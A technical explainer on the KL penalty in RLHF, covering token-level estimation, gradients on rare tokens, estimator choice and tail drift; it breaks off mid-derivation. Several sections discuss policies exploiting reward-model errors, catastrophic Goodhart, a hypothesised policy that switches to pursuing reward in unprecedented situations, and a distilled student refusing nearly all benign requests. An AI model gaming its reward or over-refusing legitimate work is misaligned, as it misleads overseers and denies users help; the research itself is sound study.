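# Keeping the probabilities of unsampled tokens under control in KL-penalised preference training

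## Preference training, the KL penalty and what training does not observe

Preference training adjusts a language model's responses towards those people prefer. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the second model scores highly. Most implementations also penalise the language model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. They usually measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how much one probability distribution differs from another.

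At each step of a response, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary but samples only one. Training programs usually estimate the KL divergence from that token alone. The probabilities of the other tokens still matter, because a widely used model generates far more text than it did in training and will eventually sample tokens that were never sampled in training.

### Logits, softmax and one sampled token

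Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. GPT-2, the OpenAI model with which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran their experiments, has a list of 50,257. The network takes in a prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and its last layer returns one raw score for each token on the list. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

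p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The program draws one token at random from these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again, until it draws an end-of-response token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given its own prefix. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this factorisation as the basis of most modern language models.

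Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. Logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 102 and 100. A raw logit can therefore change a lot during training while the model's behaviour stays the same. Any measurement of drift has to use probabilities or differences between logits, since z_i − z_j equals log(p_i / p_j).

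### From supervised model to policy

Most later work follows the recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and OpenAI reused it with small changes for ChatGPT.

About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts in all. This produced the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Further training starts from this model, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference model.

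Labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, across 33,000 prompts. From these rankings the researchers trained a reward model, which is a language model whose output layer returns a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. For each pair of responses in a ranking the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the response the labeller preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead. Only the difference between the two scores enters, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

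In the last stage the model in training, now called the policy, writes responses to 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The quantity it maximises, on average over the policy's own responses, is

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

with π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model. The logarithm is positive when a response has become more probable than it was under the reference model. The weight β sets the price: a large β holds the policy close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward. Labellers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, though that model's training also mixed in ordinary pretraining text.

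Ziegler and colleagues had used the same penalised reward three years earlier. They found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences from the reference model, so in some experiments they varied β during training. A controller raised β when the measured KL was above a target and lowered it when the KL was below, changing β by at most 2% each time.

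All these experiments used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which restrains how far each update moves the policy from a recent copy of itself. This restraint is separate from the penalty against the reference model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to one prompt and rewards each by how it compares with the rest of its group. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response in place of a reward model, for instance by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model or sampling. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), DPO has become a standard alternative for open-weight models.

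### KL divergence in two directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens,

KL(P, Q) = Σ_i P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Its value also depends on which model comes first. Preference training penalises the reverse KL, KL(policy, reference), which averages the log-ratio over tokens weighted by the policy's probabilities. Forward KL puts the reference model first and weights the average by the reference model's probabilities.

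A vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no", is enough to show the difference. The values use natural logarithms.

| Case | Reference (yes / no) | Policy (yes / no) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy almost drops "no" | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Policy takes up "no" | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

If the policy in the upper row reduced the probability of "no" to zero, the reverse KL would rise only to log 2, about 0.69, while the forward KL would grow without limit. The usual penalty is therefore small when the policy drops one of the reference model's options, but large when it adopts an option that the reference model made improbable.

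### Why the penalty is there

Averaged over the policy's own responses, the penalty separates into two terms:

−β KL(π, π_ref) = β E[log π_ref(y|x)] + β H(π)

E is that average, and H is the entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. The term with π_ref favours fluency because it rewards text that is probable under the reference model. The entropy term favours diversity. Ziegler and colleagues gave both reasons for using the penalty. Their labellers judged only the style of a continuation, for example whether it was cheerful, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

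Preserving diversity requires a KL penalty even when the reward is perfect. Korbak and colleagues (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if one response scores highest, the policy that maximises reward alone puts all its probability on that response. They call this distribution collapse. In practice, samples become less fluent and more repetitive. The penalty reduces the problem but does not remove it. In six text-generation tasks in *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), reinforcement learning without a penalty moved the model far from the original and removed much of its diversity. The KL-penalised objective of Ziegler and colleagues capped how far the model moved, but diversity still fell and training was very unstable.

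The remaining reason is that the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy can find responses that exploit its errors. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts, each with a different β, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

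Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall more closely. Human labels are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(a − b log d), which rises, peaks and then falls as d grows. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are fitted constants. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites a similar inverted U in direct policy optimisation, so the shape does not depend on having a separate reward model.

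Gao and colleagues had less encouraging results for the penalty itself, because changing β did not change the gold score that a policy had at a given KL. It only made the run settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL, which they compare to stopping training early. They add that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. It also comes from one synthetic set-up, so it does not settle the question for preference training in general. They also warn against relying too much on KL as a measure of how a policy has changed. Some changes raise the KL without affecting the reward, while a very small, targeted change could alter behaviour substantially and add little KL.

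The KL penalty remains the most common restraint in RLHF in 2026, but its role has shrunk elsewhere. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes current practice as a small fixed β or, in many RLVR recipes for reasoning, no KL term. RLVR uses programs to check answers, and these are much harder to exploit than reward models. The developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two recent large models, train without the penalty. In a recipe for terminal agents, Lambert and his co-workers found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero.

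### How programs usually compute the penalty

The formula for KL divergence contains a sum over the vocabulary at a single prefix, and over every possible response when it compares whole responses. Programs avoid both sums by sampling. The policy has already generated a response, and the average of the log-ratio over such responses is the reverse KL by definition, so a program can take the log-ratio of the one response it has. In simplified form, the steps that Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* prints in its chapter on regularisation are these:

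```
response = sample(policy, prompt)              # one token per prefix

z_pol = logits(policy, prompt, response)       # whole vocabulary,
z_ref = logits(reference, prompt, response)    # at every prefix

lp_pol = log_softmax(z_pol)                    # still whole vocabulary
lp_ref = log_softmax(z_ref)

lp_pol = keep_sampled(lp_pol, response)        # one number per prefix
lp_ref = keep_sampled(lp_ref, response)

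penalty = beta * sum(lp_pol - lp_ref)
```

The decisive step is `keep_sampled`, which discards the log-probabilities of all unsampled tokens. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, a continuation had 24 tokens, so each of the two networks returned 24 × 50,257 scores, or about 1.2 million. A calculation of this kind keeps only 24 log-probabilities per network, one for each sampled token. The other logits affect these values only through the softmax denominator.

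Training programs don't have to discard this information. Lambert's code also computes a KL over the full vocabulary from the same arrays, with one extra line. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) write in *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models* that training programs avoid the exact sum because of the memory it needs. Programs also differ in how they use the sampled token's two log-probabilities. Some take the plain difference, known as k1. Two common alternatives are k2 and k3, and GRPO uses k3, as the formula in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) shows. All three use only the sampled token at each prefix.

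### Three distributions that training does not observe

Suppose the prompt is "Name a fruit" and the policy answers "Apple". The policy also assigned a probability to "Pear", an unsampled token, at the same prefix. Both networks computed a score for "Pear", and the program discarded both scores.

The text "Name a fruit: Pear" is itself a prefix, with its own distribution over the next token. If no response in training began with "Pear", this prefix is unvisited. Neither network ever ran on it, so no scores were computed there, not even ones that were later discarded. Training can still change its distribution, because the same parameters produce the distributions at every prefix. Unvisited prefixes vastly outnumber visited ones. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows roughly 10^113 different 24-token continuations, while Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million episodes. New prompts from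 users add more unvisited prefixes.

Offline methods such as DPO learn from a fixed set of responses and don't sample from the policy during training. If the dataset has "Apple" as the preferred answer and "Potato" as the rejected one, "Pear" is an unseen response. In online training, a response that gains probability is more likely to be sampled later, and the reward model and KL penalty can then act on it. Offline training can't correct "Pear" in this way, even if it becomes very probable.

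The three overlap, because an unseen response diverges from the dataset at some prefix, with a token the dataset does not contain there, and then continues through prefixes the dataset does not cover. They still need separate treatment. For example, an exact sum over the vocabulary would include unsampled tokens in the penalty, but would have no direct effect at a prefix on which the networks never ran.

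The usual code seems to imply that the KL penalty constrains only the sampled tokens and leaves the probabilities of all the others free to drift. This section examines that claim, which goes further than the criticism by Wang and colleagues that sampled-token estimates have high variance or bias. Suppose a prefix has three possible next tokens, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and the policy gives 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The policy has almost eliminated the last token, and the full reverse KL is about 0.21. Yet on half of all visits to this prefix, the program samples the first token, whose log-ratio is exactly zero, and records no departure from the reference model.

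## What the sequence-level KL penalty constrains

Counting every visit to the prefix changes the result in the three-token example. On half of the visits the program records a log-ratio of zero, on 49% it draws the second token and records 0.49, and on 1% it draws the third and records −3.00. The average is 0.49 × 0.49 − 0.01 × 3.00 = 0.21, which is the full reverse KL. The probability that the third token lost moved to the second token and raised its log-ratio.

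In expectation, the KL penalty also constrains the probabilities of unsampled tokens, so they cannot drift freely. Rare tokens can drift more easily, because the penalty acts on them weakly and a batch of samples seldom contains them. At prefixes that the policy hardly ever reaches, token probabilities can drift almost freely.

### From whole responses to single prefixes

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its log-ratio is a sum:

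log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = Σ_t log [π(y_t|x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)]

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the left side is the sequence-level KL. The right side can be averaged one position at a time. Hold the prefix c fixed and average over the token that the policy draws next. Each token v has probability π(v|c), so the average is

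Σ_v π(v|c) log [π(v|c) / π_ref(v|c)]

This is the full-vocabulary KL at that prefix, with every unsampled token in it. Averaging over prefixes as well gives the chain rule:

sequence-level KL = Σ_c π(c|x) × KL(π(·|c), π_ref(·|c))

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write the same identity as an expected sum of next-token KLs along a response. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, add that treating a whole response as a single action is equivalent to treating each token as a separate action, provided that later tokens count as much as earlier ones, as they do in RLHF.

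The weight π(c|x) is the probability that the policy reaches the prefix. Suppose the policy answers "Name a fruit" with "Pear" once in a thousand times, and the distribution over what follows "Pear" has moved by 5 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). That change adds only 0.005 nats to the sequence-level KL. At a prefix that the policy reaches once in a billion responses, the same change adds five billionths of a nat. For a prompt outside the training set, the weight is zero because the objective averages only over training prompts.

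The weights come from the policy, not the reference model, so the policy can reduce the penalty for a changed branch by no longer entering it, even if the reference model entered it often.

### The pull on a single logit

The chain rule establishes that a token counts, but not how strongly the penalty acts on it. For that, fix one prefix and write p_v for the policy's probability of token v, q_v for the reference model's, and z_v for the policy's logit. Raising z_v increases p_v and decreases all the other probabilities in proportion to their size:

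∂p_u/∂z_v = p_u (1[u = v] − p_v)

where 1[u = v] equals 1 if u and v are the same token and 0 otherwise. Applying this to the reverse KL gives

∂KL/∂z_v = Σ_u p_u (1[u = v] − p_v) (log(p_u/q_u) + 1) = p_v [log(p_v/q_v) − KL]

The "+ 1" drops out because the probabilities always sum to one. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) and *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) derive this formula for on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher on responses the student writes. The algebra is the same with the policy as student and the reference model as teacher. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) states the one condition, that the reference model must give positive probability to every token the policy might choose, since otherwise the KL is infinite. A softmax meets this condition.

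Take a vocabulary of five tokens, with a KL of 0.079 nats between the two distributions:

| Token | Reference q | Policy p | log(p/q) | Gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.288 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.000 | −0.020 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.405 | −0.048 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.916 | −0.040 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −1.609 | −0.017 |

Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so the first falls and the other four rise. Token 5's probability has fallen to a fifth of its reference value, the largest relative change of any token, yet its logit changes least. Token 2's probability still equals its reference value, but its logit rises slightly more than token 5's because its log-ratio of zero is below the average of 0.079. A small step taken directly on the logits raises both probabilities by almost the same percentage, even though token 5 needs to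 grow fivefold to return to its reference value and token 2 doesn't need to grow.

The factor p_v causes this. If token 5's probability falls further and token 1 gains what it loses, the gradient shrinks from −0.017 at p = 0.01 to −0.004 at p = 0.001 and about −0.00001 at one in a million. The log-ratio grows only logarithmically as p_v falls, so the gradient still goes to zero. The forward KL gradient, p_v − q_v, approaches −q_v instead, so it continues to push the token's probability back up.

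*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* cautions that this affects the speed of training, not its end point, because the minimum of the reverse KL is still at p = q. The derivative of expected reward with respect to z_v contains the same factor p_v, so the reward and penalty gradients both shrink as p_v does. But updates at other prefixes also change z_v through the network's shared parameters. Those changes need not shrink with p_v, so the penalty on a rare token can be too weak to counteract them.

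It is harder to say how slowly a token's probability recovers in practice. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) prove that, for a model whose logits are free parameters, the number of steps needed to restore a token under reverse KL grows at least as fast as a power of 1/p, up to a logarithmic factor, where p is the token's starting probability. The exponent is 1/(1 + ln(V − 1)) for a vocabulary of V tokens. It is about 0.42 for five tokens but only 0.085 for GPT-2's 50,257, so the bound alone guarantees little delay at realistic vocabulary sizes.

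The experiment by Strauss and colleagues is better evidence. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using programming prompts that required Python libraries released after the student. On prompts where the student initially gave the first token of the correct name a probability of 0.001 or less, reverse KL raised that probability slowly. A shortage of samples can't explain the delay, because they computed the KL over the full vocabulary. However, the student had to learn tokens it had never favoured, whereas a policy in preference training starts with the reference model's probabilities and would only have to recover them.

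So far the formula treats one prefix in isolation. The exact gradient of the sequence-level KL also depends on what comes after the token. In the result of Strauss and colleagues, rewritten for a policy and a reference model, it is

π(c|x) p_v [log(p_v/q_v) + F_v − F]

F_v is the KL over everything that follows v, and F is the KL over everything from prefix c onwards, including the choice of v. If F_v is the same for all tokens, the bracket reduces to the earlier one. Otherwise the penalty favours tokens after which the two models have similar distributions, even if those tokens have low probability under the reference model.

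This effect can be large in distillation. Strauss and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on 6,000 prompts, half harmful requests and half benign. Its teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests, but after training the student refused nearly all of them. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models' predictions differ little over them. In RLHF, by contrast, the policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so every F starts at zero, and a reward acts alongside the penalty. The distillation result therefore suggests the direction of the pressure in RLHF but doesn't measure its size there.

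### The price of changes in the tail

The KL itself shows how much a change costs. Suppose the policy raises one token from probability q to a and scales the others down evenly. The KL at that prefix is

a log(a/q) + (1 − a) log[(1 − a)/(1 − q)]

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the first term alone as an approximation when a is small but much larger than q. By the full formula, raising a token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand adds 0.006 nats to the KL divergence. With β at 0.05, a gain of 0.0003 in expected reward would offset the penalty for this thousandfold increase. Raising the same token's probability to one half adds 6.2 nats, so the penalty prevents an improbable token from becoming common unless the reward is substantial.

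Removing tokens also adds little to the KL penalty. If the policy deletes a set of tokens that together held 10% of the probability and scales up the rest proportionally, the KL is −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats, whether the set contains one common token or 50,000 rare ones.

These are KL divergences at a single prefix, and the chain rule sums them over the response. A policy that raised some token's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand at each of 1,000 positions would add 5.9 nats per response, and on average one such token would appear in each response. Large changes in the tail add little to the sequence-level KL if they affect few prefixes, but a considerable amount if they affect every prefix.

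### What a batch of samples contains

Everything above concerns expected values, but training uses finite batches. If a batch visits a prefix 64 times, a token with probability 0.001 at that prefix has only a 6% chance of being sampled at least once (1 − 0.999^64). Raising that chance to 95% would take almost 3,000 visits.

Few prefixes receive that many visits. All responses to a prompt share the first prefix and then diverge. Suppose two responses that have matched so far pick the same next token 70% of the time. Among 64 responses there are 2,016 pairs, and on average fewer than two pairs still match after 20 tokens and practically none after 50. A long prefix therefore usually gets one visit, and the program records one token there.

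The sampled tokens carry some indirect evidence about the unsampled ones. If the policy cuts a token's probability from 0.020 to 0.001 and spreads the difference over the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, each of those tokens acquires a log-ratio of 0.019, so each visit that samples one of them records a small departure. But if the policy only moves probability between rare tokens, the log-ratios of the other tokens don't change. For example, if the reference model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.998, 0.0019 and 0.0001, and the policy swaps the last two, neither rare token appears in 88% of batches of 64 visits, and every log-ratio recorded in those batches is zero.

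Such gaps average out over a long run if the estimate is unbiased and the program uses it correctly, but these conditions do not always hold. Similar prefixes also share parameters, so samples from one help constrain another. How well this works depends on the network, and the chain rule does not guarantee it.

A token with probability 0.001 will rarely appear in a single short response, but it matters more over many samples. A model that reaches the same prefix a million times will produce the token there about a thousand times, and a user who requests 100 responses from that prefix has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once. The risk also grows with length. If unwanted tokens have a combined probability of 0.1% at each of 1,000 positions, 63% of responses will contain at least one. After such a token, the model continues from a prefix that may never have appeared in training.

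Sampling temperature also changes the tail. At temperature T, the program divides all logits by T before the softmax, and values above 1 flatten the distribution. At T = 1.5, the probability of the policy's fifth token in the table above rises from 0.010 to 0.031. A program that always takes the most probable token never produces this fifth token.

### Which changes count as drift

Preference training is meant to make some responses more probable than others, so some departure from the reference model is intended. Separating the intended changes from drift requires knowing which policy maximises reward minus the KL penalty.

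*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which forces the probabilities to sum to one. For each response, the derivative of the objective must be zero:

r(x, y) − β (log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for the policy gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and colleagues show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising KL(π, π*). The reference model is then the prior belief, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and π* is the updated belief.

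For two responses to the same prompt, Z cancels:

π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] × exp([r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β)

If two responses have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and they keep their relative probabilities. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave normally. Its target distribution assigns zero probability to every response that contains a curse and scales the probabilities of the rest by a common factor. A system that stopped cursing but also began to prefer one polite greeting over another, equally good one would have drifted.

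The same test works for single tokens if we replace a response's reward with a token's value. Brown and colleagues define this value as the expected reward from that token onwards, minus the penalties still to come. A token's optimal probability is its reference probability times exp((Q − V)/β), where Q is the token's value and V depends only on the prefix. Tokens that follow the same prefix and have equal Q should therefore keep their relative probabilities from the reference model.

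This applies to the five-token table if token 1 leads to better responses and tokens 2 to 5 are equally good. If the optimal probability of token 1 is 0.60, the others should share the remaining 0.40 in their old proportions, which gives 0.182, 0.109, 0.073 and 0.036. The policy in the table has 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01 instead. The optimal distribution has a KL of 0.045 nats and the policy has a KL of 0.079, so the drift among the four tokens accounts for 0.034 nats. The exact penalty includes this drift, but with β at 0.05 the drift adds only 0.0017 units of reward to the penalty.

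By this measure, much of the diversity that models lose in training is not drift. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the regulariser determines which distribution is optimal, so the usual intuition that reverse KL seeks one mode and forward KL covers them all does not carry over here. The paper's conference version identifies common conditions under which the optimum is itself concentrated, including a small β and equal verifiable rewards.

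With β at 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses makes the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy e^10, or about 22,000, times what it was under the reference model. When two responses have equal rewards, the ratio stays the same. If the reference model was 1,000 times as likely to produce one correct solution as another, the optimal policy is too.

Comparing a trained policy with π* also assumes that the network can represent π*. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policies were bigram models, in which each token depends only on the one before it, and the reward was 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. For small β, π* is close to the reference model with invalid strings filtered out. Across eight random reference models with β at 0.02, the trained policies produced valid strings 99.6% of the time, but their total variation distance from π*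 (0 for identical distributions, 1 for distributions with no overlap) averaged 0.70. Other bigram models came within 0.36. A transformer can represent far more than a bigram model, so these numbers are a poor guide to the size of the problem in real training. They do show that when the network cannot represent π*, the penalised objective can be higher for a collapsed policy than for one closer to π*.

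### When a tiny KL allows an enormous reward

The low price of tail changes has an extreme consequence if rewards in the tail are large enough. Kwa and colleagues split the reward U that training maximises into the true utility V and an error X, so that U = V + X. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if

e^(sx) × Pr(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The central theorem states that for any heavy-tailed distribution of rewards with a finite mean, there is another distribution whose mean is as high as one likes and whose KL divergence from the first is as small as one likes.

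The proof uses the kind of change priced above. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of all rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. Those responses now add at least about c to the mean reward. The cost is roughly (c/t) log(1/Pr(U > t)), and with a heavy tail it goes to zero as t grows. Here are the costs with c = 10 for two simple tails, one heavy and one light:

| Threshold t | New share of responses above t | KL if Pr(U > t) = 1/t³ | KL if Pr(U > t) = e^(−t) |
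|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In every cell, the mean reward rises by about 10 or more. With the heavy tail, the policy can achieve this gain with almost no KL by choosing rarer and more extreme responses. With the light tail, the KL required stays near 10 nats, and Kwa and colleagues prove that for light tails, bounding the KL also bounds the mean reward.

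Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models by reweighting whole responses according to reward and computing the next-token probabilities that would produce the new distribution. The chain rule guarantees that the next-token KLs are small as well. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility light-tailed, the reward can grow without limit while the average utility is no better than the reference model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The optimal policy can't be used for comparison in this case because its constant Z, the reference model's average of exp(U/β), is infinite.

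The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL both grow during ordinary training with a fixed β, which might still improve utility. They consider it more dangerous to hold the KL at a finite target, as the controller of Ziegler and colleagues does, because the policy can then gain reward by making rare exploits more extreme without raising the KL. The failure cannot occur when the reward is bounded, as in RLVR that scores answers as right or wrong. Strictly speaking, it also can't occur with any limit on response length, since a finite set of responses has a highest reward. The theorem therefore matters in practice only if rewards are heavy-tailed up to very large values.

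Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed rewards in two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The rewards looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling rewards. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's responses, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average reward by about 0.02 and its KL divergence from Llama by 13 nats.

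This result is reassuring for those two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. It also means that catastrophic Goodhart probably doesn't explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded utility, relaxing the penalty raises utility without limit. Because Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and utility depend on each other, for instance because the features that inflate the reward also make a response worse.

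A different divergence can close the gap in theory. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence of order above 1, so the optimal policy weights responses by a truncated power of the reward instead of an exponential. A fixed budget of this divergence then limits the reward for sub-Weibull tails, which are a broad class.

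### Situations that are new to the reference model

A small KL is also less reassuring where the reference model's probabilities are guesses. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a reference model trained to predict people whose behaviour one trusts. Even if the model predicts those people well and the policy stays close to the model, the KL from the policy to the people can be infinite. Suppose the people never take some action, the model gives it a probability of 0.001 because its training data don't rule it out, and the policy copies the model exactly. The KL penalty is then zero, even though the policy sometimes takes an action that the people never take.

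The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor, which averages over all computable hypotheses about how people behave and gives simpler ones more weight. For any hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then switches to pursuing reward. Past data can't count against this second hypothesis, and if a short program can describe the event and the reward, it is only slightly more complex than the first. The predictor must therefore assign some probability to the switch. If the extra description takes 20 bits, that probability is at least about one in a million, and a policy that does switch incurs a total KL penalty of at most about 14 nats over its whole lifetime. More training data hardly helps, because it only makes simple unprecedented events scarcer, and extremely slowly.

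Language models are not ideal Bayesian predictors, and Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak to show the failure exactly. However, they fine-tuned a language model by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards Mixtral 8x7B, a pretrained model with no preference training. Mixtral still gave some probability to simple behaviours in a new situation, and the policy exploited this. They call the results bad but not catastrophic.

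They do not conclude that KL is the wrong measure. Total variation distance, for example, would be worse even if the reference model imitated people perfectly. A limit of 0.01 on that distance would let a policy take any action 1% of the time, however improbable the action was under the reference model. If the reference model gave an action a probability of 10^−300, taking it 1% of the time would add nearly 7 nats to the KL divergence.

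## How the penalty is estimated and where it enters the update

The gaps that unsampled tokens leave in a batch average out over many samples only if the program computes the right update from each sampled token. The update depends on the formula the program applies to the token's log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and on whether it subtracts the result from the reward or differentiates it as part of the loss. One popular combination applies a different divergence from the intended one, another applies no penalty, and a third can push the policy away from the reference model.

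### Three estimates from one token

Let δ = log(π/π_ref) be the log-ratio of the sampled token. The three common estimates are

k1 = δ

k2 = δ²/2

k3 = e^(−δ) − 1 + δ

The term e^(−δ) is the inverse ratio π_ref/π. Its average over the policy's samples is 1, because weighting it by π leaves π_ref, which sums to 1. The e^(−δ) − 1 that k3 adds to k1 therefore averages to zero, so both estimates equal the reverse KL in expectation. The expected value of k2 is half the mean squared log-ratio, which is close to the KL only when the two distributions are close.

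These are the values for the five-token example, where the true KL is 0.079:

| Sampled token | Policy's probability | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.41 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.04 | −0.92 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −1.61 | 1.30 | 2.39 |
| Average | | 0.079 | 0.063 | 0.079 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

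Single k1 samples range from −1.61 to 0.29, with a standard deviation more than four times the KL. Averaging 64 samples still leaves a standard error of 0.043. Reducing the error to a tenth of the KL would take about 1,900 samples at this one prefix.

Many practitioners prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less than k1. But in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that its variance can become extremely large when the tails of the two distributions differ. If the policy cut token 5's probability to one in a million and moved the lost probability to token 1, the standard deviation of k3 would rise to about 50, while that of k1 would stay below 1.

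### Reward or loss

InstructGPT's training subtracted k1 from the reward, and GRPO made k3 a separate term in the loss. In simplified form, for one sampled token, the two versions are:

```
delta = lp_pol - lp_ref

# k1 in the reward
score = reward - beta * stop_gradient(delta)
loss  = -score * lp_pol

# k3 in the loss
loss  = -reward * lp_pol + beta * (exp(-delta) - 1 + delta)
```

In the first version, `stop_gradient` makes the program treat the penalty as a fixed number. A large penalty lowers the score, so the update makes the sampled token less probable. In the second version, the program differentiates the penalty formula.

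Neither version necessarily gives the full gradient. The expected penalty is Σ_v π(v) k(v), and the policy affects it both through the probabilities π(v) and through the values k(v). By the product rule,

∇E[k] = E[k ∇log π] + E[∇k]

An estimate in the reward contributes only the first term, and an estimate in the loss contributes only the second. To evaluate them we need one more identity, that the average of ∇log π over the policy's own samples is zero:

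Σ_v π(v) ∇log π(v) = Σ_v ∇π(v) = ∇1 = 0

The main results follow in a few lines, first for a single prefix and for samples from the current policy:

- **k1 in the loss.** The reference model is frozen, so ∇k1 = ∇log π, which averages to zero. The reference probabilities have disappeared, and no regularisation remains.
- **k1 in the reward.** Since the loss term is zero, the reward term E[δ ∇log π] must be the whole reverse-KL gradient.
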